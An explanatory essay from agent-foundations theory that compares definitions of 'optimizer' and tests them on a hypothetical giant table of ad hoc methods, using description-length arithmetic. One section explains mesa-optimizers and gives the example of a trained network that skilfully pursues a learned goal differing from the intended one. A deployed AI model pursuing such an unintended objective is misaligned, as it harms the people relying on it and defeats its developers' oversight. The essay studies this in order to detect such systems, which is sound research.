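# Giant tables of ad hoc methods and whether they count as optimizers

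## What a definition of "optimizer" is for

In AI safety theory, an optimizer is, roughly, something that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. A chess program steers towards won games, and a person saving for a house steers towards owning one. Many arguments about the danger of powerful AI depend on this concept, but researchers have found it hard to say which things it covers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agents within the field, has produced several competing definitions, which people test on odd cases. One is a giant table of ad hoc methods, an imaginary system that holds a separate special-purpose procedure for each of a vast number of goals and runs whichever one fits. Whether such a system is an optimizer depends on the definition and on what people want the definition for.

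### Objective functions and description length

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. In one example from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), each number x scores (x² − 2)², and the goal is to find the lowest score. The number 1 scores 1, 1.5 scores 0.0625, and the square root of two scores 0, the minimum. For a nail factory, the score might be the number of nails produced per dollar of inputs.

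For anything a system does, someone can write down an objective function that gives exactly that behaviour the top score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case, a function that returns 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a brick gets the top score on such a function, so a useful definition of "optimizer" has to require more than scoring well on some objective.

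Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a thing in a fixed language. Its technical name is Kolmogorov complexity, which Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines as the length of the shortest program, plus any input the program reads, that prints the thing and then halts. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500)` prints a string of 1,000 binary digits that repeats 01 to the end. The program is 15 characters long, or 120 bits at eight bits a character. If the 1,000 digits come from tossing a coin instead, almost certainly no program does much better than quoting them, because there are far fewer short programs than 1,000-digit strings. Fewer than one such string in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Both strings take 1,000 bits to store, but their description lengths differ by a factor of at least about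 eight.

The choice of language matters little for long strings. A translator from one language to another is a program of fixed length, so switching languages changes any description length by at most a fixed amount. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the shortest description of every string, so in practice people work with upper bounds.

A description can also start from something already given. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) uses K(y | z) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives z as input. If y and z are the same, K(y | z) is close to zero, since the program only has to copy its input. Now let z be the coin-toss string and y the same string with digit 417 flipped. Describing y without z takes about 1,000 bits. Describing it with z takes a short instruction to flip a digit plus about ten bits to say which one, because ten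 bits are enough to pick out one position in 1,024. The difference between the two lengths measures how much z helps in specifying y. If z were an unrelated run of coin tosses, the difference would almost certainly be close to zero. Strings can also encode machines, and the same calculation then measures how much a blueprint for one machine shortens the blueprint for another.

### Three definitions

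Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The example is again a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, computes the slope of (x² − 2)² there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 partway through, the program still ends with the same answer. (The essay allows any starting number, but a negative one leads to minus the square root of two, where the function is also zero.) A team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint behaves similarly. If somebody removes a wall, they rebuild it. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

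Flint judges whole systems, such as builders together with their bricks, and warns that the question "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer when X is only a part. His verdicts also come in degrees. A system is more robust if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. It is retargetable if a microscopic change would leave it still converging, but on a different target. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make it put a vase on a different shelf, while no comparably small change makes a ball roll anywhere except to the bottom of its valley.

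Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a tool for the job. The example comes from Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which treats agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. Most image classifiers don't qualify either, since training has shaped them to make few errors but they do no searching of their own, whereas a planning algorithm that compares plans does.

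The word "explicitly" makes some cases hard to classify. Newton's method finds 1/√x by repeating one line of code, which replaces y with y(1.5 − xy²/2). With x = 2 and a first guess of 0.5, the next values are 0.625, 0.693 and 0.707, which approach 1/√2. Repeating the line drives the error |x − 1/y²| to zero, but neither that error nor any other score appears in the code, so a strict reading of the definition excludes the method. A looser reading would include it by requiring only that an inspector could work out the objective from the mechanism without much difficulty, but this makes the boundary vaguer. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they concede in a footnote that search itself may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

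In 2022, John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, defined what he calls general-purpose search by its function: it takes any problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He was reacting to a common picture of search as generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which hardly describes how a person plans a trip to the grocery store. They find a gap in the calendar, pick the shop nearest to where they will be then, and leave the exact route for later. On this account, an observer evaluates consequences to check that the process works, but the process itself need not evaluate them. The process is retargetable because the goal is an input. It can also call itself on smaller problems, such as finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento as the first part of a route to Seattle.

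### A toaster, a thermostat and a path-finding program

The definitions give different verdicts on quite ordinary devices.

| System | Flint | Hubinger and colleagues | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster with bread in it | Yes, weakly | No | No |
| Thermostat with heater and room | Yes | No | Barely, if at all |
| Path-finding program | Doubtful alone, yes in a car that replans | Yes | Yes, for routes |

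The toaster is a known objection to Flint's definition. Bread in a running toaster ends up brown or burnt wherever it sits in the slot, even if someone shifts it halfway through. *A new definition of optimizer* (2021), a LessWrong forum post, adds more examples. A rocket burning its fuel converges on an empty tank, and two chemicals react until only the product remains. An animal starving in a place without food converges on having no body fat, so the definition would count it as an optimizer for thinness even though it is searching for something to eat. Nearly any process that changes in a steady direction seems to meet the definition.

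Flint's partial answer is that these are weak cases. A toaster survives few kinds of disturbance, and its dial can change its target only slightly. The starving animal is also a weaker example than it seems, because dropping food into the enclosure would end the convergence. But these systems still count as optimizers under the definition. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, accepts this in its wiki page *Defining optimization*, treating systems with attractors as dull optimizers and agents as the interesting class.

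A thermostat does better than a toaster on Flint's measures. The room returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window, and a small turn of the dial changes the target. The thermostat also stores that target, which meets part of Hubinger and colleagues' condition. But it doesn't compare candidates. It only turns the heater on when the reading falls below the setting. In Wentworth's terms, it accepts a goal, but that goal can only be a single number, and the output is a switch position, which is hardly a plan.

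The path-finding program shows the reverse pattern. A*, a standard example, extends partial routes across a map and gives priority to those with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. It therefore searches over candidates with an explicit score, and it is also retargetable in Wentworth's sense because it accepts any start and end point on the map. (How wide a "fairly wide" class must be is an open question. A program that can plan every drive in North America and nothing else is general in one way and very narrow in another.) However, the program alone fits Flint's definition poorly. If someone overwrites its list of explored places during a run, it may return a bad route or crash, like most software. In a car that replans from its current position, the same program is part of a robust optimizing system. A program that minimises a function in one step, by solving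 algebraically for the point where the slope is zero, fits Flint's definition even less well because it has no intermediate guess to disturb.

### Recognising mesa-optimizers

The word "optimizer" is mainly useful in machine learning, where developers choose an objective instead of writing a system's behaviour by hand. A training process then adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network scores well on that objective. The training process is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings. The trained network may be a bundle of reflexes, or it may run a search of its own, for its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and they call the training process the base optimizer. How often training produces mesa-optimizers is a separate, empirical question.

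Mesa-optimizers are a concern because no programmer writes their objectives. A mesa-optimizer's objective only has to have produced good scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, a network whose objective is to reach doors and one whose objective is to reach red things earn identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second network will navigate just as skilfully, but to the wrong place. A network that had only memorised its turns would be more likely to get lost. The danger is that a network can remain skilful when its goal no longer matches the intended one, and an inspector would want to find this before anyone uses the network.

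*A new definition of optimizer* suggests that the main use of formalising the term may be to detect mesa-optimizers, and nobody building such a detector would want it to flag leaves and toasters. It might even flag a network of pure reflexes, if the network's activity reliably settled into some pattern. A review posted beneath Flint's essay similarly objects that if convergence on a target is what matters, pandemics and runaway global warming become optimization risks alongside AI, although they call for quite different remedies. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, meaning the ability to steer a whole class of environments without knowing beforehand which one it will be. A definition can also be too narrow. If it requires an objective that someone can find written down in the system, it may miss a network that pursues an objective by other means.

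None of the proposals has won general acceptance. Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. There is still no accepted formal definition, according to Dovetail's wiki, and people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. In December 2025, Daniel C, writing on the thermodynamics of optimization, still took convergence on an attractor as the typical picture and described it as a reduction of entropy in one part of the world.

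In July 2026, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* introduced another definition. It defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes an amount of optimizing power, a target function, and a probability distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution doesn't change. More power never lowers the expected score, and as power grows without limit, the expected score approaches the highest value available. A toaster doesn't qualify, because it can't be given an arbitrary target function. But these conditions all concern the output distribution and don't specify how the map produces it from the target function.

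## The generalisation-based definition and the system that satisfies it

A program that looked up every answer in an enormous list could meet the conditions in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, provided the list covered every target function. To exclude such a program, a definition needs some condition on how an optimizer succeeds. In 2021 Chantiel, a LessWrong user, proposed that whatever makes an optimizer good at its objective should also be useful for other objectives. A toaster doesn't meet this condition because its parts are little help with anything except browning bread. A person who is good at making money does, since they could use many of the same abilities to win an election or hide from the police.

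Chantiel set out this idea in two posts, *Defining "optimizer"* on 17 April and *A new definition of "optimizer"* on 9 August. Chantiel starts from the claim that every optimizer implements some optimization algorithm, whether in software, nerve cells or anything else. A program that emulated the optimizer would contain a part that was in effect its objective function. Replacing that part would give an optimizer for something else, with most of the program unchanged. The August post also describes a system that fits the definition but that Chantiel suspects is not an optimizer.

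### Three versions

The August post restates the April definition because Chantiel thought the original wording was wrong. Under the restated definition, referred to here as the modification version, a system is an optimizer if it scores unusually highly on some objective function and if, for each of a very wide variety of other objective functions, some reasonably concrete change with a reasonably short description would make it score unusually highly on that function.

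Chantiel explains the vague terms. A change has a "reasonably short" description if describing it takes significantly fewer bits than specifying a high scorer on the new objective without referring to any other system. A score is "unusually" high if very few of all possible things would score as well. LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* describes a way to quantify this. If it would take a million random tries to find a result at least as good, the result represents log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization. However, the number depends on what counts as a random try, and there is no standard way to draw a random thing from all possible things.

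Without the word "concrete" in the definition, every rock would be an optimizer, because "this rock, except that it's great at making paperclips" would be a short change to a rock. Chantiel concedes that making this precise might be tricky.

The August post then drops the requirement that the system already scores highly on something and keeps only the condition about short changes. The reason is that optimizers sometimes fail badly. Chantiel's example is someone who orchestrates a war to improve the world and makes it much worse. Such a person probably still achieves some intermediate goals, such as raising an army, so Chantiel wasn't sure the change was necessary. But some optimizers might fail at everything, and the definition is simpler without the requirement.

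The relaxed version has a problem that the post doesn't discuss. Suppose a printed book contains the full code of a powerful optimization program. Typing the code into a computer and adding the objective is a short change, and it turns the book into a high scorer on almost any objective. The book therefore seems to satisfy the relaxed version, even though it does nothing on its own. The modification version would at least require the book to score highly on something before it is changed.

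Chantiel was unhappy with how complicated the definition had become and ended with an informal one, the explanation version. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system can do well by some objective "for a reason that generalizes". The reason generalises if the explanation of the system's success can help someone create or understand systems that score highly on a very wide variety of other functions.

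### Humans, cattle and toasters

Humans are optimizers under this definition because a change to a person's psychology could make them obsessed with paperclips or cardboard boxes, and they would then apply their intelligence to those. An AI system with a utility function or reward signal qualifies for the same reason. Nobody can write down the required edit to a human brain, but the definition only requires that one exists and is much shorter than a design, from scratch, for an equally capable paperclip maker. That seems plausible, though Chantiel doesn't try to estimate either length.

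Evolving populations also count as optimizers, since someone could change which traits lead to reproductive success. Cattle breeders do this when they breed only from the cows that give the most milk. Their rule is short, and inheritance and mutation then raise milk yield over generations.

Toasters don't count as optimizers under this definition. Chantiel doubts that a concrete change turning a toaster into a paperclip optimizer could be described in significantly fewer words than the paperclip optimizer alone. A paperclip factory might use a toaster's spring and wire, but these are a negligible part of the design. Most tools and inanimate objects fail to qualify for the same reason.

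Annealing is a harder case. When a metalworker heats a piece of metal and lets it cool slowly, its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. Programmers copied the idea in an algorithm called simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts bad changes less often as a simulated temperature falls. The two processes are very similar, but Chantiel's definition gives a reason to call only the program an optimizer. The program's energy function is a replaceable piece of code, so the same program can plan delivery routes or lay out a circuit. The forces between atoms in a bar of steel are fixed, and no short change would make the bar plan delivery routes. A machine that anneals physically but lets its users set the interactions between its elements, as D-Wave's quantum annealers do, would also count as an optimizer.

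### A chess program full of chess

The first comment on the April post objected that the definition describes a "general optimizer" rather than an optimizer. Some chess programs consist largely of hand-written rules of thumb, perhaps with a manual of openings. Such a program would be hard to adapt to checkers, backgammon or Go, so it seems to fail the definition, even though it is very effective at winning chess games. The LessWrong reference page similarly describes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as having a great deal of optimization power in chess and almost none in any other field. By that account, a very narrow system can still be a strong optimizer.

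Chantiel replied that a chess program with a planning or search algorithm would still help a designer build an optimizer for something else. The designer could keep the algorithm and replace the rules of thumb, the model of the chessboard and the goal. An optimizer for one thing doesn't have to be easy to turn into an optimizer for another, as long as it gives the designer a useful start.

How much the chess program helps depends on how much of the checkers program it already contains. Suppose that a good checkers program takes 100,000 bits to specify from scratch, and that 10,000 of these are a search algorithm that the chess program also contains. A designer who has the chess program still has to specify the other 90,000 bits. The description is then only 10 per cent shorter, while Chantiel's definition requires it to be "significantly" shorter. The reduction may well be this modest in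 practice, because search algorithms for board games are short and a program's knowledge of a particular game can be long. The reply therefore shows that the chess program helps, but not that it shortens the description enough to satisfy the definition.

A chess program with no search, only a stored response to every position it is likely to meet, would fit the definition less well, because its responses would be no use for checkers. Chantiel allowed that an optimization algorithm that doesn't generalise might be possible, but didn't know how to construct one. The August post adds a clause for "obfuscated" optimizers, whose objective is so entangled with their mechanism that no short change can replace it. In all these cases, the definition might exclude something that is an optimizer. The table of methods raises the opposite problem, that the definition might include something that isn't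 one.

### Building the table

Chantiel describes the system in one sentence of the August post. It is an enormous system with an ad hoc method for any objective function anyone can think of, plus a way of choosing which method to use. The following construction is smaller but has the same structure.

A hypothetical system stores a numbered list of a million programs, one for each of a million objective functions. Each program is a million bits long and scores unusually highly on its objective. The programs are unrelated, in the sense that describing any one of them takes about a million bits even given all the others. A selector receives an objective, finds its number in an index and runs the program stored under that number. The system takes about a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

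Suppose a table covers a million safes, and each objective is to open one of them, with a score of 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. The manufacturer chose each combination, a string of a million binary digits, by tossing a coin. Method 417 dials the combination of safe 417. Knowing the other 999,999 combinations doesn't help anyone work out this one, so the methods are as ad hoc as possible. When a customer types in a safe's serial number, the table opens that safe.

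It matters that the selector uses an index, because an index only matches a request to an entry and doesn't compare candidates. If the selector instead simulated every stored method, scored each result on the objective it had received and ran the best, the table would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It would be searching a million candidates for one that scores highly on an explicit objective. It could also pick the least bad method for an objective that isn't on its list. If the methods were no better than random tries at the new objective, the best of a million would represent about 20 bits of optimization, which would be useless for opening a new safe, since that takes a million bits.

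### The test in bits

Chantiel left the definition in words, but conditional description length gives a natural way to write it down. Write K(y) for the description length of a blueprint for y, and K(y | S) for its description length given a blueprint for S. For an objective function f, define two quantities:

- L(f) is the smallest value of K(y) among all systems y that score unusually highly on f.
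- L(f | S) is the smallest value of K(y | S) among the same systems.

S passes the test on f if L(f | S) is much smaller than L(f). The relaxed version counts S as an optimizer if it passes on a very wide variety of objectives. The modification version also requires S to already score unusually highly on some objective. The minimums for L(f | S) and L(f) may belong to different systems. For example, the shortest route to a paperclip maker might lead to an obsessed human when starting from a human, and to a factory when starting from scratch.

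For safe 417, L(f) is about a million bits. Any system that opens the safe contains the combination in some form, because someone could run the system and copy down the digits it dials. A much shorter description of the system would therefore give a much shorter description of the combination, but a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such description.

Now suppose the designer has the table. The instruction "always use method 417" describes a system that opens the safe. Picking out one entry in a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Writing "always use method" in the programming language might take another 200 bits, whichever entry is chosen. L(f | S) is then at most about 220 bits, compared with a million bits from scratch, so the table makes the description more than 4,000 times shorter. The same holds for each of the other safes. If there were twice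 as many safes, picking out an entry would take only one more bit.

The table therefore passes the relaxed version if a million objectives are varied enough. The modification version also requires it to succeed at something now, which it does if it runs method 1 by default. Requiring the designer to change S rather than take parts from it would not exclude the table, because the designer could fix the selector on a single entry. That is a small, concrete change, much smaller than the one that would make a person enthusiastic about paperclips.

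The table does better than a compact search program, because no system can save a designer many more bits than its own description length. The designer could always write out S first and then use it, so L(f) can't exceed K(S) plus L(f | S) by more than a small amount. A table of a trillion unrelated bits can therefore save the designer far more than a search program with a short description can.

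Suppose a 10,000-bit search program can score highly on any of a million objectives, each of which takes 2,000 bits to state. (The safes don't fit this example because their objectives take far longer to state.) A high scorer written from scratch now takes about 12,000 bits, 10,000 for the search program and 2,000 for the objective. A table that covers the same objectives still holds a separate million-bit method for each one.

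| What the designer starts with | Bits needed for a high scorer on one of the objectives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 12,000 |
| A toaster | about 12,000 |
| The search program | about 2,200 |
| The table of methods | about 220 |

The search program shortens the description by a factor of five to six, and the table shortens it by a factor of more than fifty. If the objectives took 200,000 bits each to state, the search program would save only about 5 per cent and might fail the test. One repair is to leave the bits that state the objective out of both sides of the comparison, so that only the means of achieving it count. A designer would then need about 10,000 bits without help and about 200 with either system. This is fairer to the search program, but it scores the two systems equally and doesn't exclude the table.

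### How running time affects the numbers

Description length ignores how long a program runs. For this reason, Ivan Vendrov's LessWrong post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) calls it a perverse measure of complexity, at least for anyone with limited computing power. When running time doesn't matter, the shortest program for a task is usually some kind of explicit search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to come out in order. It is probably among the shortest sorting programs, but sorting 20 different items takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average, or about 77 years at a billion shuffles a second.

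The same trick applies to blueprints. A program could go through every possible blueprint in order of length, calculate each one's score on f, and print the first that scores unusually highly. The program might take 1,000 bits plus the length of f's statement, so L(f) is at most about that total for any objective that a program can evaluate this way. If the objective takes 2,000 bits to state, a program of about 3,000 bits can produce a high scorer from scratch, even if every high-scoring blueprint is a million bits long.

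The table still passes, with 220 bits against 3,000, although the margin is much smaller. Other optimizers may fail. If a person knows nothing about the objective, a designer who wants them to optimize for it has to state it in full, which takes 2,000 bits. The person then saves the designer at most about 1,000 bits, however intelligent they are, because a brute-force search that takes about 1,000 bits to specify could replace their intelligence. So the test has to account for running time to match Chantiel's own verdict on humans.

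"The first blueprint that scores highly on f" is also similar to "this rock, except that it's great at making paperclips". Both descriptions identify a system by its success without specifying how to build it. Chantiel uses the word "concrete" to exclude such descriptions, and a limit on running time has much the same effect in a formal setting.

Instead of a fixed limit, the test could use a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. If the shortest high-scoring blueprint has a million bits, a brute-force search has to try roughly 2^1,000,000 candidates, which adds about a million bits to its total. That restores the original figure, as long as no faster search exists. Even if the table's program had to read through all trillion bits to find the right method,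 its total would rise by only 40 bits, to about 260.

The safes example doesn't need this repair. A full statement of what opens safe 417 has to include its combination, so a brute-force search for the combination needs a million bits just to recognise success. But this also makes the example unusual, because anyone who has the full objective already has the answer. Most objectives that people care about, such as making paperclips cheaply, are short to state and hard to achieve. For those, the figure of a million bits from scratch depends on how heavily running time is counted.

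The definition is also hard to apply in practice. To show that a system passes, an inspector has to show that no short description from scratch exists, and there is no general method for doing so outside special cases such as coin tosses. The Dovetail wiki page *Defining optimization* warns that a formal definition may not let anyone determine in practice whether a system is optimizing, and Dovetail is looking for workable methods as well as a definition.

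### "It has a method for that"

The explanation version might escape the problem, because it concerns why a system succeeds. The table opened safe 417, most obviously, because it has a method for opening that safe, but it is less obvious whether this reason generalises.

Chantiel suggests two ways to formalise the explanation version, and the table can pass both. One is to write explanations in a formal language and check whether a reasonably simple translation turns the explanation of one system's success into an explanation of another's. For the table, the explanation might be that entry 417 holds a method for objective 417, and that the selector runs entry 417. Replacing 417 with 418 throughout is a very simple translation, and it gives a correct explanation of how the table opens the next safe.

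The other suggestion uses an intelligent agent that isn't clever enough to invent the system alone. Someone explains to the agent how the system works, then asks it to build optimizers for other objectives. If the agent succeeds, the system counts as an optimizer. An agent given a complete account of the table, including its contents, can open any safe on the list by copying the right entry.

The argument against counting the table as an optimizer is that an agent would gain little from learning its principle without its contents. The principle is to store a method for every objective and look up the right one, so the agent would still have to discover the methods, which is the whole difficulty. By contrast, an agent that understood a few paragraphs about A*, the path-finding algorithm, could write a path-finder for a different map, or a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles, without seeing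 the original code. Even knowing why one of the table's methods works wouldn't help with the others, since method 417 works because its digits match the lock on safe 417, which explains nothing about safe 418.

The two systems also differ on objectives that nobody foresaw. *thoughts on dangerous learned optimization*, another LessWrong post, points out that a system could behave exactly like an optimizer without the same kind of cognition. The author still finds the concept useful because it helps predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions, where an optimizing model will go on optimizing and another model might break. For the safes on its list, the table behaves just as it would if it were working out the combinations, but it has no entry for a new safe. "It has a method for that" is then false, whereas "it looks for the shortest route" remains true of A* on a map that its programmer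 never saw.

Thane Ruthenis makes a related point in a comment on Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). Agents in the real world often face situations they have never met, for which they can't have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, agents that can work out a new response have an advantage. Wentworth agreed and said the post should have included this.

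A defender of the table could reply that every competent system relies on some information specific to its task. A* needs a map of France to plan a route there, and that map is no use in Japan. If every part of the explanation had to generalise, neither A* nor the table would meet the definition. If only one part had to, the table would meet it, since its selector works the same way for every objective. The defender could also say that the selector works with new contents. It will open new safes if given their combinations, just as A* will plan routes in Japan if given a map of Japan.

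The comparison fails because the two systems need different inputs. A map of Japan only describes a problem, and the general part of A* finds the route, whereas a new entry in the table is already a solution, which the general part of the table only retrieves. This supports the view that the reason for the table's success doesn't generalise, and it fits Chantiel's requirement that the explanation should help someone create other systems. Chantiel evidently intended this result, having remarked in the August post that an optimizer with only ad hoc methods is impossible to imagine.

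The explanation version has no rule for distinguishing a problem from its answer, or for deciding how much of a system's contents belongs in its explanation. For a safe, the full statement of the problem includes the combination that opens it. A limit on the length of explanations would keep the stored combinations out, but it would restrict the size of the explanation rather than the kind of reason it gives. So the explanation version can exclude the table only with a theory of explanation that nobody has supplied.

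### Lookup tables and general search

The same issue came up for Wentworth's notion of search in an August 2022 exchange under Vendrov's post. Vendrov had used "search" for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. Wentworth preferred the functional definition, which doesn't mention candidates. Vendrov pointed out that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by direct calculation, without ever trying a wrong answer. Wentworth accepted that in this usage "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" mean almost the same thing.

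Another commenter thought the definition was far too broad because it seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. The reply was that the definition excludes methods "specific to a small number of problems", because search is about general problem solving. According to the reply, AI researchers have historically used the word "search" in this way, and this is the sense that matters for mesa-optimization and general intelligence.

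The reply does exclude a small lookup table. A list of the combinations to ten safes is specific to ten problems, which is too few to call it general. A list of a million combinations is specific to a million problems, which isn't a small number, so the reply gives no reason to exclude it. But both lists work in the same way. If the number of problems is what counts, then a list becomes a general search process once it is long enough.

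The commenter could try applying the condition to each stored method rather than the whole table. The table would then fail, because each of its methods is specific to one problem. But Wentworth's account also allows a search process to store some answers. Wentworth describes storing solutions to common subproblems as a general-purpose trick that mostly speeds up a search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, thought this was as much a heuristic as any other, since it applies the strategy of tackling a hard problem by finding a related easier one, and a problem with a known answer is the easiest kind. A route planner that stores the route from Los Angeles to Sacramento is still a search process. If it stored every route anyone would ever request, its search algorithm would never run, and it would behave like a table. An account that allows stored answers therefore needs a way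 to determine how many are too many.

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, wanted to narrow the definition differently, by reserving "search" for processes that generate proposals and then weigh them. A program can solve least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered data, with one matrix calculation, which Sourbut considered a powerful heuristic rather than search. But someone who needs to fit a line might recognise the type of problem, recall the matrix method and judge that it will work before carrying it out. That still involves weighing a proposal, even if the first is so good that no second is needed.

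The table's selector does almost the same, since it recognises an objective, recalls a method and carries it out, but it doesn't judge the method. On Sourbut's account, that omission would disqualify the table however many entries it had, which improves on a definition that counts the problems a system can solve. But a designer could have the selector briefly simulate the stored method and check that it scores well before running it. The table would then propose and weigh, but its methods would be as ad hoc as before. This check would guard against a damaged entry, but it would not help with an objective outside the list.

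Chantiel made two suggestions about the table in the August post. One was to amend the definition to exclude a system that is just a giant group of parts, each of which is good for one objective but doesn't help specify something that scores highly on another. The other was to leave the definition alone, on the grounds that a system with such broad abilities might be powerful and dangerous anyway, and that the main reason to call anything an optimizer is to detect power and danger.

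## How many objectives a table of methods can cover

The table of a million safes covers fewer objectives than the system Chantiel imagined in *A new definition of optimizer*, which has a method for "any objective function you can think of". If the phrase is taken literally, nobody could build that system, even for a very simple world. Misclassifying systems is a less serious flaw in a definition if those systems are all impossible to build.

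### Counting the rows

Suppose twenty yes/no features, such as whether the door is open and whether the light is on, completely describe an outcome. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes. The simplest kind of objective function marks each outcome good or bad. Each outcome can receive either mark regardless of the others, so there are 2^1,048,576 such objectives.

| Yes/no features | Outcomes | Ways to mark outcomes good or bad |
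|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 8 | 256 | about 10^77 |
| 9 | 512 | about 10^154 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10^315,653 |

A large computer could hold a row for every objective over five features. At nine features, the table would need more rows than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Finer scores increase the number of objectives further. With twenty features and scores from 1 to 100, there are 100^1,048,576 objectives.

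Chantiel's phrase can also be read more weakly, as covering only the objectives someone could think of. Nobody could think of most of these objectives, because a typical one has no description much shorter than the full list of 1,048,576 marks. A person who thought of a new objective every second for eighty years would get through about 2.5 billion. A table could hold that many rows, but its builder would have to know in advance which objectives to include. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^300, or 10^90, sensible texts of 300 characters. Even if only one in a billion of them stated a distinct objective, a table covering all those objectives would need about 10^81 rows.

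### The work moves to the selector

A builder could save rows by storing a method for each outcome instead of each objective. Every objective ranks at least one outcome highest, so 1,048,576 methods are enough for all 2^1,048,576 objectives if each method reliably brings about its outcome. However, the selector can no longer just look up the objective in an index. It has to find an outcome that the objective ranks highest, and doing so is itself optimization.

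This argument, which is original to this report, leads to a dilemma. A table with a row for each objective can use a plain index as its selector, but it covers a vanishing share of the objectives. A table with a row for each outcome can cover every objective, but its selector is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition and a general-purpose search process by Wentworth's, so it is correct to count the whole system as an optimizer. The methods in this second table are also no longer ad hoc. The method for outcome 417, for example, succeeds on every objective that marks that outcome good, which is half of all objectives.

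The selector's task may be very easy. If the objective arrives as a list of marks, the selector can read down the list until it reaches a good one. If it arrives as a program that the selector can only run on one outcome at a time, and only one outcome is good, finding it takes about 524,000 runs on average. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a LessWrong post, reports a remark by the alignment researcher David Dalrymple that solving such problems under worst-case assumptions is trivial because brute-force search already does it. But brute force soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 266 features, there are more outcomes than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could try them all or store a method for each. Outside toy worlds, a selector with this breadth needs a cleverer way to search, which makes it more like an ordinary optimizer.

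The selector could also be a list. Each entry would only have to name the best outcome, which takes 20 bits instead of the million bits of a full method, but the list would need an entry for every objective, so the number of rows would return to 2^1,048,576. Alternatively, the person making the request could name the outcome they want, as a customer names a safe by its serial number, and a plain index could look it up. But there are only 1,048,576 such requests, and anyone with a different kind of objective would have to do the optimization outside the table, by working out the best outcome before asking.

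A more promising idea is for the selector to run the method for whichever stored objective is most similar to the new one. Whether this works depends on how the selector measures similarity. Suppose it counts the outcomes that two objectives mark the same way, and compares a typical new objective with a trillion stored ones chosen at random. Two random objectives agree on about half of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 512 outcomes. Even the closest of the trillion will therefore agree with the new objective on only about 50.3 per cent of outcomes, so its method has about a 50.3 per cent chance of producing a good outcome for the new objective.

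A method stored for one objective may fail at another, even if the two objectives agree on every outcome except the one that the method produces. For example, an objective that rewards cheap nails and one that rewards cheap nails made without injuries agree about most possible factories. But the cheapest factory may be cheap because its machines have no guards.

Matching works well when similar objectives have similar solutions, as with deliveries to neighbouring houses. To match well across a wide range of objectives, the selector needs a measure of similarity that reflects which differences matter. Such a measure would help with objectives that aren't on the list, so the system would succeed partly for a reason that generalises. The system might still not be a search process, since it compares requests with other requests and never ranks outcomes. Matching can therefore avoid both sides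 of the dilemma, but only for a system that is no longer a counterexample to Chantiel's definition.

The same is true of a table that combines its methods. Suppose a builder stores forty methods, two for each of twenty features, with one setting the feature to "yes" and the other to "no". Each objective gives every feature one of 100 possible weights, positive or negative, and scores an outcome by adding up the weights of its "yes" features. The selector checks the sign of each weight, which takes twenty steps. There are 100²⁰, or 10^40, such objectives, and the forty methods cover them all. But each method is used for an enormous number of objectives, so none is ad hoc.

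### What "a very wide variety" can mean

Counting objectives is a poor way to measure the "very wide variety" that Chantiel's definition requires. A machine that always produces outcome number 1 succeeds on exactly half of all objectives that mark each outcome good or bad. If a system has twenty methods, each for a different outcome, and a selector that checks which of those outcomes are marked good, it fails on only one objective in 1,048,576.

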